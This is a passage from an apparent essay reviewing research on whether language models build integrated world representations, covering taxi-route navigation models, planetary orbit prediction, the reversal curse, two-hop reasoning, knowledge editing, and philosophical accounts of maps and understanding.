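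Beckmann and colleagues found that the signal is weaker when the destination is far away, when the route so far is unlikely, and when the true intersection's direction overlaps with many others. The noise grows as the ride gets longer. The origin and destination were typically 9 moves apart in training, but 32 apart in the rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. The signal drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations make up 0.1% of situations in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test rides, but they account for 57% of the test rides that ended in an illegal turn.

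A typical error then unfolds as follows:

1. Late in a long ride, the signal for the true intersection weakens.
2. Noise and overlap make the direction for a different intersection the strongest.
3. The model favors moves that are legal at that intersection.
4. The move it picks does not exist at the taxi's real location.

Many slips end harmlessly at the third step because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, a pattern the researchers call *affordance packing*. In a harmless slip, the mistaken intersection typically has all the same legal moves as the true one, and the model can use its earlier positions to recover the correct location. In what they call fatal slips, the two intersections typically share only a third of their legal moves.

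Some illegal turns don't follow these steps exactly. The table lists the four main types and the effect of removing the noise from the position code.

| Type of error | Share of illegal turns | State of the position code | Illegal-move probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A partly similar wrong intersection is strongest | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection is strongest, but others still influence the move | 90% |
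| Full corruption | 29% | An almost unrelated intersection is strongest | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A signal to stop the ride is active, with high noise | 74% |

The model assigned most of the remaining illegal turns a probability below 0.1%, but random sampling selected them.

The researchers could also make the model take illegal turns by weakening the signal and adding noise in situations where the model had its position right. In another experiment, they pushed the activation toward a specific wrong intersection. At the highest strength, the model's preferred move became illegal in 48% of cases, and each of these moves was legal at the wrong intersection.

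### The other tests and a repair

The detour test produces the same kinds of error. Forcing the model to make its least likely legal move once does no particular damage to its internal encoding of position. But that move usually leads away from the destination, so repeated forcing creates long, improbable rides in which position is weakly encoded.

The compression test measured something other than what its designers intended. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In all 146 pairs, the activations at the end of both routes identified the same, correct intersection. The model made its errors later, when it continued the routes.

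The test is also strict. A pair of routes passes only if every move in 30 continuations of 85 moves each, 2,550 moves in total, has a probability above 1% after both routes. If each move failed independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000, only about 8% of pairs would pass. When the researchers kept the two routes fixed and changed only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest.

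To check their diagnosis, they added the direction of the taxi's true intersection to the activation after every move. This improved all three results.

| Test | Original model | With stronger position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The edit eliminated about two thirds of the rides with an illegal turn. The rest of the network could evidently use a correct position when given one, so a wrong map can't have caused most of these errors. But the edit eliminated only about a quarter of the failures in the detour test. The researchers also had to supply the true position themselves, so the experiment shows where a fault lies but not how to train a more reliable model.

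Training can affect how often a model loses its position, however. Two smaller models trained on the same random walks had maps of similar quality, but they had the wrong intersection in 0.6% and 0.2% of test steps, compared with 1.5% for the larger model. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained the better of the two for *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They point out that a transformer can look up any earlier token, so predicting the next token doesn't force it to maintain a compact summary of its current situation. They therefore also trained the model to produce activations from which a small network could predict the next activation, given the next token. Both smaller models were also trained on about six times as many tokens as the larger one, which may explain part of their advantage.

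### Models with poor maps

The two models trained on shortest routes failed for a different reason. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three.

| | Shortest | Shortest, with simulated traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection found by the probing test | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
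| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success with adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Vafa and colleagues therefore seem to have been largely right about these two models. The models represent direction fairly well but street layout poorly. That was enough to find the shortest route between most pairs of intersections, but not to recover after a detour.

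The 12.7% figure depends partly on the method used to read the position. In a separate experiment on the shortest-route model, the method based on averages was correct 54% of the time and a trained linear probe 92% of the time, so the model's activations contain more information about position than the table suggests. But editing the position along the probe's directions redirected the model in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for the averages. Even with trained probes, the researchers could recover few of the connections between intersections.

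The likely cause is the training data. Shortest routes rarely take a street in an unhelpful direction, so training on them does little to teach a model what happens after such a turn. The random walks also provided about 40 times as many tokens, and the study doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of different routes. Vafa and colleagues saw a similar contrast in Othello. A model trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When 10% of moves were random detours, the model trained on random games still produced legal games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the one trained on championship games.

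### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

A model can also predict well without having learned the law behind the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, according to which the force between a planet and its sun is

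F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

They trained the model further on a small amount of data for a new task and observed how it generalized, rather than probing its activations. A model that already represents masses and distances should learn to predict forces from a few examples. They gave it the true forces for 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

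They then trained it on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, an automated search for formulas, to describe its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

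Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that the extra training destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment and fitted a linear probe to the activations of the original model. On new kinds of solar systems, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the model's own predictions after the extra training. That training had weakened the encoding of speed and distance, and all its examples had a star of the same mass.

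This reply makes the nonsensical formulas much weaker evidence about the original model, but it doesn't show that the original model had learned Newton's law. The probe still had an average error of about 25%, and the formula that best described its predictions contained 1/r² plus another term that isn't in the law. Internò and colleagues also didn't test whether the model uses the force to predict orbits.

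Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer a different explanation. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, whose initial vectors were random, so it had to learn which tokens stood for nearby positions. It did so imperfectly, with an R² of 0.86. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates.

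The networks encoded different things depending on how many previous positions they could use. With 100 previous positions, their activations encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The networks with more history also predicted better. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network can apparently also predict an orbit by continuing the ellipse, without relying much on the force.

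Vafa and colleagues also found that models trained on Othello often treat different boards alike when the same moves are legal on both, which they took as a sign that the models don't extrapolate from the full board. But the taxi model groups intersections in the same way and still distinguishes nearly all of them, and the grouping helps when it makes a mistake. Grouping by legal moves is therefore compatible with an accurate map.

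### From streets to language models

The taxi model is useful because its world is simple, with a few thousand intersections, eight possible moves and one correct outcome for each move. Researchers can calculate the taxi's true position at every step, compare it with the position represented in the activations, and correct the represented position if it is wrong. Most prompts to a language model don't define a single correct state, so a similar diagnosis would be much harder.

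The training was also unusually thorough. The 4.7 billion tokens of random walks cover fewer than 10,000 streets, so each street appears hundreds of thousands of times on average. Language models learn many facts from far fewer mentions, so an almost complete map of Manhattan is weak evidence that their knowledge of obscure towns or people is equally complete.

The mechanism of the errors may carry over to language models more readily. If a language model stores many entities in superposition, a weak signal for the right one could lead it to give a fact about another. If so, the two entities should have similar representations, and strengthening the signal for the right one should correct the answer. Both predictions can be tested on facts that a model sometimes gets right. But interference is only one possible explanation. The information may instead be missing, as the models trained on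 shortest routes illustrate.

The experiments also test only part of what integrated knowledge requires. The taxi model combined streets into routes it had never seen, but it answered only one type of question. The researchers didn't close a street to see whether the model would change every route that used it.

Tests on language models themselves are small and cover older models. Vafa and colleagues gave eight models puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often judged a further statement possible after one set and impossible after the other. Its compression score was 0.21, and the best model scored 0.53. Long routes explained the taxi model's low score, but these puzzles are short, so length can't explain GPT-4's. The models wrote out their reasoning before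 answering, though, and the inconsistency could have arisen in that reasoning.

In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on orbits. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training text contained a lot of physics. This resembles Lucille's failure to recall a name she recognizes when she hears it. However, the experiment didn't include the same prompt with the numbers identified as forces.

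## Failures to recall, combine and update stored facts

When o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mispredicted the forces on a planet, they may have lacked the law of gravity, failed to recall it when given a list of unlabeled numbers, or recalled it and misapplied it. Most evidence for fragmented knowledge is ambiguous in this way. An answer that depends on stored facts can fail at any of four steps.

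| Step that fails | What the model gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Nothing that depends on the fact | The fact, whatever the cue |
| Retrieval | The name of Tom Cruise's mother | The name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son |
| Combination | The director of *Jaws*, and Steven Spielberg's year of birth | The year in which the director of *Jaws* was born |
| Revision | The name of a new president | The name of the new president's spouse, whom the model knows from before |

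Storage failures are hard to prove because a model that fails with every cue researchers have tried may succeed with another, as Lucille did when she heard the name Gretl. Failures to recall, combine and update facts are easier to isolate because researchers can first check that the model states each fact correctly by itself.

### Facts that work in one direction

The best-known retrieval failure is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues invented celebrities and wrote one fact about each. One set of facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another put the description first. Each of these sets had 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. A third set gave facts in both orders, so that a model could learn that such statements are reversible. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained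 it further) on these sentences and asked it questions in both directions.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set, which suggests it hadn't even partly learned the reverse. Difficulty with logic doesn't explain this, because GPT-4 readily infers "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B".

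Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This comparison favors naming the parent, because the pairs came from GPT-4's correct answers. But the Llama-1 models, which were not used to choose the pairs, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why an attribute need not lead back to its subject

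The reversal curse can occur even when researchers find shared attributes in a model's activations. If the activation at "Daphne Barrington" contains the film she directed, the model has apparently connected the two, but that activation exists only while the model is processing her name. A question that starts from the film produces a different activation, from which the model has to find her name.

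A small example shows how a network can store a link that works only one way. Suppose activations have four entries, with these invented values:

| Item | Activation |
|---|---|
| Daphne Barrington | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Uriah Hawthorne | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Director of *A Journey Through Time* | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Composer of *Abyssal Melodies* | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Let W be a matrix whose third row is (1, 0, 0, 0), whose fourth row is (0, 1, 0, 0), and whose other rows are zeros. Multiplying Daphne's activation by W gives the director's, and multiplying Uriah's gives the composer's. But multiplying the director's activation by W gives (0, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying it by the transposed matrix Wᵀ, which swaps the rows and columns of W, would give Daphne's. So the weights contain everything needed for the reverse answer, but the network never computes with Wᵀ.

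Recovering the subject from an attribute is even harder when many subjects share that attribute. The direction that Chanin and colleagues found for "located in France" represents what French places have in common, so it can't identify Lyon specifically. Some reversals are also invalid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reverse of a fact has to use the inverse relation, so simply swapping A and B may test for an inference that the model shouldn't make. "Lyon is in France" supports "France contains Lyon", but not "France is in Lyon".

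Ordinary training does little to build the reverse link, because learning to predict the next token of "A is B" makes B more likely after A but does not train the model to predict A from B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks. On the same reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. A fine-tuning method designed to avoid the reversal curse raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

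*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that larger training sets won't solve the reversal curse either. A few words are very common and most are rare (Zipf's law), so many facts will be scarce even in trillions of tokens, and a scarce fact may appear in only one order. The paper proposes training on every text a second time with its words reversed, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

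### Two entries for one fact

The reversal curse still affects newer models under ordinary training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model from 2025, on invented facts. The model scored close to 0% on reversed questions, even though its training data contained many other facts in both directions.

They then tried two training methods that hide words. BERT learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Gemma received each sentence with some words hidden and learned to predict the complete sentence that followed. The table gives accuracy on reversed questions. For the simple relations, the researchers trained small networks from scratch instead.

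| Facts | Filling in hidden words | Predicting the sentence after a copy with hidden words | Either method, if the first name is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column supports the training-signal explanation. The networks learned to recall A when given B only if their training sometimes required them to predict A.

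The researchers also asked whether a repaired model stores one fact that it can use in both directions. At the point where the model answers, the MLP activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. If a fixed operation still connected the two, the difference between them should have a recognizable pattern, but a linear probe could not find one. In Gemma, the probe could not tell this difference from the difference between a fact and an unrelated one. In BERT, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same subject.

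Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both methods store the two directions as separate entries. Their probe would miss a nonlinear connection, and they averaged the distances over only 20 facts. Still, a model that answers correctly in both directions may have learned each direction separately.

### Two known facts, one unknown answer

Answering "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" takes two steps. Researchers call the result of the first, here Steven Spielberg, the *bridge entity*. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built such questions from 30 relations in the database Wikidata. They discarded any question with a direct link that would let a model skip a step, and scored each model only on questions for which it knew every individual fact. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

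The large open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions from memory, but at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt contained the facts, with invented names so that memory couldn't help and 16 other chains of facts as decoys, all three models correctly answered every two-step question and at least 94% of three-step questions. The models can therefore combine two facts, but they do it unreliably when both have to come from their weights.

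Longer chains were hard even with the facts in the prompt. At six steps, accuracy was between 4% and 29%. It rose to between 36% and 71% when the prompt used real names, which let the models use their memory as well as the prompt. Combining the two sources evidently helps, since accuracy from memory alone was only 2% to 6%.

Detkov and colleagues found a sharper drop when the prompt contained a random network of 50 to 60 nodes. The same three models correctly named a neighbor of a given node at least 99% of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about one time in seven. This task is harder than the one with Wikidata facts because each node has several neighbors and the model also has to rule out nodes only one step away.

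*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a failure on even simpler prompts, in models trained from scratch with up to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three people's birth years, statements linking three other people to them by shared birth year, and a question asking for a birth year. The best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. These models had only general pretraining, on a trillion tokens, so their results are weak evidence about the best current models.

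GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, does much better. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, it can complete about half of the tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes without writing out a chain of thought (CoT). The estimate is rough because the model solves nearly all the available tasks. Astra's gains are clear on tasks that need several sequential steps, including one that requires following a chain of look-ups. It can also answer some questions that require linking four or five facts from memory, though less reliably as the number of facts grows.

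### New facts that do not combine

A model may have memorized the answer to a two-step question about real people, because a web page may state, for example, the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. To rule this out, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on 693 pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-step question with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers then tested the models on the two-step questions for the other 243 pairs.

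Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts. When asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse, they did well if they could first write down that Russ was married to Hay, but no better than chance if they had to answer directly.

The order in which the layers retrieve the two facts could be one cause. If the network retrieves the name of Russ's spouse in layer 20 but retrieves Hay's birthplace in layer 10, the spouse's name comes too late to be used in finding the birthplace. But if facts are spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs should be in a workable order by chance. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but this didn't help. Neither did extra training to make the bridge entity (Hay, in this example) appear in the activations.

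The models could, however, combine the facts if both had appeared in the same training document or if both were in the prompt. Llama 3 could also sometimes combine an invented fact it had learned, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", with what it already knew about Scala. It correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required such a combination. It knew the second fact for only about 65% of them, so it made the connection in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. No shortcut could produce these answers, so they are good evidence that a model can combine separately learned facts without writing out its reasoning.

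Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity, here Hay, has to play two incompatible roles. When the model learns about Russ's marriage, it learns to produce an activation from which it can output the word "Hay". But to look up Hay's birthplace, it needs an activation like the one it has when it reads "Hay", and the two activations may differ.

### Where the second step breaks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using an eight-layer transformer trained on facts about made-up symbols. The model learned every fact individually, and its training also included two-step questions that used some of them. The table calls the facts used in those questions "practiced".

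| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Perfect, after long training |
| Not practiced | Practiced | Improves later in training |
| Practiced | Not practiced | Near chance |
| Not practiced | Not practiced | Near chance |

Only the second fact turned out to matter. To see why, the researchers took the activation in layer 5, where the network had already found the bridge entity, and replaced it with the activation for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong, because the network represented the same entity differently depending on which fact had led to it. As training went on, the answer stayed correct more often after the replacement, and accuracy on new questions rose as well.

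So the network did develop a shared code for each entity, and unpracticed facts also produced it, but the failure came at a later step. When a network answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers can find the answer and its upper layers only have to convert it into an output, so the upper layers never have to look up a new fact from an entity found lower down. In line with this, a linear map from layer 5 could predict the final activation almost perfectly for single facts, but not for two-step questions.

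Zhang and colleagues repaired the network in two ways. First, they trained the upper layers on the facts that had not been practiced, using activations instead of words as input. Second, they used the same weights for the top four layers as for the bottom four and ran the activations through the network twice. In this *looped* design, the layers that can look up a fact run twice, and the network succeeded on all four kinds of question. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a looped design too, which might partly explain its results.

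Written reasoning has a similar effect without changing the network. Once the model has written "Steven Spielberg", it processes the name as input from the first layer and has only one more fact to recall. This helps less with the reversal curse, because a model that can't get from the parent to the child has no intermediate name to write. It would have to list likely celebrities and check who each one's mother is.

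### Pulleys that lift nothing

A model that reasons in writing can still fail if its representation of the situation is too crude. Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested this in *LLM world models are mental* using pulley systems, which reduce the force needed to lift a weight by a factor called the *mechanical advantage*. With a mechanical advantage of 2, a person needs half the force but has to pull twice as much rope. The factor depends on how the ropes and pulleys are connected. The researchers gave three versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the code for 810 diagrams and let the models reason in writing before answering.

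The models gave the right factor, from 1 to 5, only 23% to 26% of the time, where chance would be 20%. But their estimates tended to rise with the true factor, with a correlation of 0.65 for GPT-4o and between 0.20 and 0.42 for the others. The models ignored the thickness of the rope and the height of the ceiling, which don't affect the answer. The best predictor of their estimates was the number of pulleys. This is a sensible clue, since systems with more pulleys often have a larger mechanical advantage, but it is imperfect because some pulleys only redirect the rope.

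Two further experiments tested whether the models considered how the parts were connected. The researchers paired each working system with one that had the same parts but could not lift the weight, and asked the models which was better. When the parts of the non-working system were scattered at random, the models chose correctly 81% of the time. When its parts were connected plausibly but transferred no force to the weight, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged 51%, no better than guessing.

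The explanations also failed to match the diagrams. In one case, GPT-4 correctly chose the working system but justified the choice by saying it had more pulleys, although both systems had three. It had probably detected the other system's disorder without using it in its reasoning.

These results suggest that the models knew some things about pulleys but could not combine them to understand how a particular system worked. But the models saw only drawing code, so they may have understood pulleys better than the scores suggest and had trouble working out the layout. The tests didn't check this by describing the connections in words. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

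### Changing one fact and not the next

When a model learns that one fact has changed, it should also revise its answers about the facts that depend on it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) called these further changes *ripple effects* in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, a model that learns that someone is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The researchers tested methods that edit a fact in a model's weights and found that these often installed the new fact without updating related ones. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

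The problem has persisted. Detkov and colleagues, citing studies from 2023 and 2026, describe models that know whom a person married and learn that this person has been elected president, but can't name the president's spouse.

The model may have failed to combine the facts, since the question takes two steps and models often fail at such questions even without an edit. Or it may have stored "the president's spouse is Y" as a separate fact, which the edit didn't change. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, which found both a route through the bridge entity and shortcuts straight to the answer. In such a model, editing the first fact would change the result of the two-step route but not the shortcut.

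The wrong answer is a clue to which of these happened. If the model names the former president's spouse, it is probably using an old entry or an old route. If it names someone irrelevant, it more likely failed to combine the facts. Written reasoning gives another clue, because a model that first writes the new president's name and then the right spouse has stored both facts and can connect them through text.

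### Identifying a city from distances

Training can also have wide effects that no training example states. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distance and compass direction between known cities and hidden ones, which had names such as "City 50337". The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. All the known cities in the training data were at least 2,000 km from the hidden city, so that the model couldn't identify it from a nearby one.

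Afterward, the model correctly named the city behind "City 50337" 56% of the time. When asked to choose a food eaten there, with the other options taken from neighboring countries, it gave the right answer 57% probability on average. No training example mentioned food, countries or the city's real name. The researchers contrast this with work on knowledge editing, where inserting a fact into a model mostly fails to update related facts.

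Each distance places the hidden city on a circle around a known one, and three such circles are usually enough to determine a point. To solve the problem this way, the model would have to use the positions of many cities together, as a person would with a map. But it may instead have learned that the distances from City 50337 resemble those it already associates with Paris. The researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't solve the task by matching them exactly to remembered figures, but an approximate match would still work.

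Either way, the new label became connected to much of what the model knew about Paris. The model had learned this connection during training and wasn't working it out from remembered examples when asked, since GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt. Treutlein and colleagues found much weaker results when a model had to combine two things it had just learned. After learning several unnamed mathematical functions from examples, the model could often state one of them, but when it had to apply one function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. This resembles the finding that models combine a new fact with an old one more readily than they combine two new ones.

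The same experiments contain an exception to the reversal curse. A model trained only to predict a function's output from its input could often predict the input from the output. The researchers suggest that it recognized a simple rule and could already invert such rules. An arbitrary link, such as the one between Daphne Barrington and her film, has no rule to invert.

### Adding a hundred cities to a map

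GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, so it only needed to attach a new name to the city. Adding a place that doesn't exist is a harder test, because the model has to give it a new location. Core Francisco Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, ran this test with a small transformer trained from scratch on 5,075 real cities. The training data identified each city only by a code number, without its name or coordinates, and gave the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or whether two lines between cities cross.

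After the network had trained on all seven tasks, the leading principal components of its activations showed a recognizable world map, even without a probe. Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the network on questions about them from one task. The fine-tuning data also included earlier examples, to prevent forgetting, and a few examples of the other tasks.

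If the network stored each city as a position on one map, it should have been able to use a position learned through one task in all the others. Training on angles did considerably improve its answers to the other kinds of question about Atlantis, but after training on distances, it could answer only questions about distance.

Combining distances with another task didn't solve the problem. Park expected a network trained on two tasks to do about as well as the better of the two networks trained on a single task, but the pairs that included distance consistently did worse. Park also trained a probe to locate cities, using 4,000 of the original ones, and applied it to the new cities in Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger in networks that had learned Atlantis partly through distances than in networks that had learned it through other tasks. In the networks that had used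 distances, the new cities also lay off the surface formed by the original ones.

When Park included Atlantis in the original training, the probe placed its cities as accurately as any others, so their location in the middle of an ocean did not cause the failure. The cause seems to be how later training changes the weights. Park suggests that fine-tuning on distances stores new cities in parts of the activation space that the other tasks don't use, even though the network uses a common map to answer questions about the old cities. Distance also produced the least typical representations of any task when a network learned it alone, but Park doesn't claim to have found the mechanism.

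This seems to conflict with the success of distance training in GPT-3.5, but the two studies differ in several ways. GPT-3.5 also learned compass directions, had read a vast amount of text about the five cities, and could solve its task by matching a label to a familiar place. Park's network was small and had to create new positions. Running a version of the Atlantis test on a large language model, with questions about climate or travel time to real cities, would help show which of these differences matter.

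### Which failures an intact structure allows

A model can fail two-step questions even when its shared structure is intact. The network that Zhang and colleagues studied represented the bridge entity consistently but still failed, because its upper layers had not learned to use that representation. Similarly, the taxi model made navigation errors even though its street map was accurate. When a model reaches the right answer by writing out its reasoning, as happened with the invented couples, the stored facts must be sound.

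The reversal curse is also compatible with shared codes for attributes. A model can represent "plays the trumpet" with the same direction for every trumpeter and still be unable to recall a particular trumpeter from that attribute. But integrated knowledge has to be available from different cues, so the curse limits how integrated a model's knowledge is even if all its shared codes work. It is also evidence against a more demanding structure, in which the model uses a single record of each fact to answer questions that start from either part of it. The separate entries in repaired models are further evidence against such a record.

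Failures to update facts can count more directly against a shared structure, because they can show that a model keeps separate versions of what should be a single fact. If a model names the new president but still gives the old president's spouse, at least one of its answers doesn't depend on the fact that changed. The Atlantis cities are the clearest case, because Park could look for them inside the network. The network still had its original map, and after training on distances it answered questions about how far Atlantis was from other cities. Only the probe and the other six tasks showed that Atlantis was not on the map.

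## What would count as an integrated picture of the world

Whether a network like Park's has an integrated picture of the world depends on what we require of one. There are six plausible conditions:

- **Shared format:** the system encodes the same kind of fact in the same way for different entities.
- **Correspondence:** relations among its internal states mirror relations among things in the world.
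- **Use:** its output depends on this structure.
- **Access:** it can reach a fact from different cues and use it in different tasks, including as a step toward another fact.
- **Joint revision:** when one fact changes, the facts that depend on it change too.
- **Consistency:** its answers can all be true together.

A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The table applies them to someone who owns an accurate atlas but can't use its index, someone who relies on a list of the distances between every pair of cities, and a resident who can walk anywhere in her town but gives poor directions.

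| Condition | Atlas without a usable index | Table of distances | Resident who gives poor directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared format | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Correspondence | Yes | Yes, for distances | Yes |
| Use | Once the owner finds the page | For questions about distance | When walking |
| Access | From a page, but not from a name | From two names, but not from a direction | On foot, but not in words |
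| Joint revision | Within one page | No | When walking |
| Consistency | If overlapping pages agree | Until someone corrects a single entry | Her routes and her directions may conflict |

### A map and a list with the same information

A table of the distances between all pairs of cities contains almost as much information as a map. On flat ground, the distances determine the cities' layout, except for which way is north and whether the layout is a mirror image. A table for 100 cities has 4,950 distances, which a map can replace with 200 coordinates.

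The difference matters when a fact changes. Suppose the table puts town A 30 km from B and 40 km from C, and puts B 50 km from C. A new survey then finds that A and B are 96 km apart. Correcting only that entry makes the layout impossible, because going from A to B through C would take 90 km, less than the straight line. On a map with A at (0, 0), B at (30, 0) and C at (0, 40), we would move B to (96, 0). The distance from B to C then becomes

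√(96² + 40²) = 104 km

without a separate correction.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, argues that this sets maps apart from lists of sentences with the same information. Moving one mark on a map changes all of its spatial relations at once. This guarantees that the new distances are consistent with each other, but not that they are correct. If the old survey had misplaced A instead of B, we should have moved A. Moving A would have changed its distance from C to 77 km and left B and C 50 km apart.

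We have to ask whether the mechanism in a brain or a language model works like a map, since neither contains one on paper. Rats have *place cells*, neurons that are each active at a particular location. Camp describes several ways such cells could find a route. In one, the brain scans a list of recorded links between pairs of locations and strings them together. In another, activity spreads from the starting cell to every cell that has been active with it, then onward in the same way until it reaches the goal. Both methods can find the same routes, but the first can miss a link or copy one wrongly. It may also have to learn a new location's links one at a time, while a more map-like system could supply them all at once. The models that Qin and colleagues tested on family trees mostly worked like the first method, combining separately stored links.

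The resident who gives poor directions resembles the cyclists described in *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019). To turn right, a cyclist usually starts by steering left. Competent cyclists do this when they ride, but most say the opposite when they explain how to turn. They have the correct information for one kind of action and contrary information for another. The resident's poor directions are therefore weak evidence that she has no accurate map, just as the taxi model's illegal turns were. But her knowledge is less integrated than that of a neighbor who can both walk the route and describe it.

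### What understanding adds to knowing many facts

Some of these conditions come from philosophers' work on objectual understanding. According to the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, understanding a subject, such as a region's geography, requires grasping how pieces of information about it fit together and explain each other. A person can know every piece and still not grasp this.

Someone might memorize that D is 30 km from E, that E is 40 km from F, and that D is 70 km from F. These distances imply that E lies on the straight line from D to F. Someone who only memorized the numbers might never notice this, but a person who understands the layout would suggest stopping at E on the way. Understanding the layout also helps with questions about changes, such as which journeys would take longer if a bridge closed.

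Catherine Elgin, another philosopher who treats understanding as a grasp of a whole subject, argues that an account can provide understanding even if parts of it aren't strictly true. Physicists understand real gases partly through an ideal gas whose molecules don't attract each other. A subway map can distort every distance and still give riders a good understanding of which lines connect. Consistency and accuracy are therefore matters of degree, and which errors matter depends on the subject. Lewis could be confused about one street and still understand Princeton fairly well.

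The idea of an integrated picture is a useful standard for judging how coherent a language model's information is, and it need not imply anything about consciousness. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a system can have internal states that represent things without having a mind or understanding language.

### When a correspondence represents something

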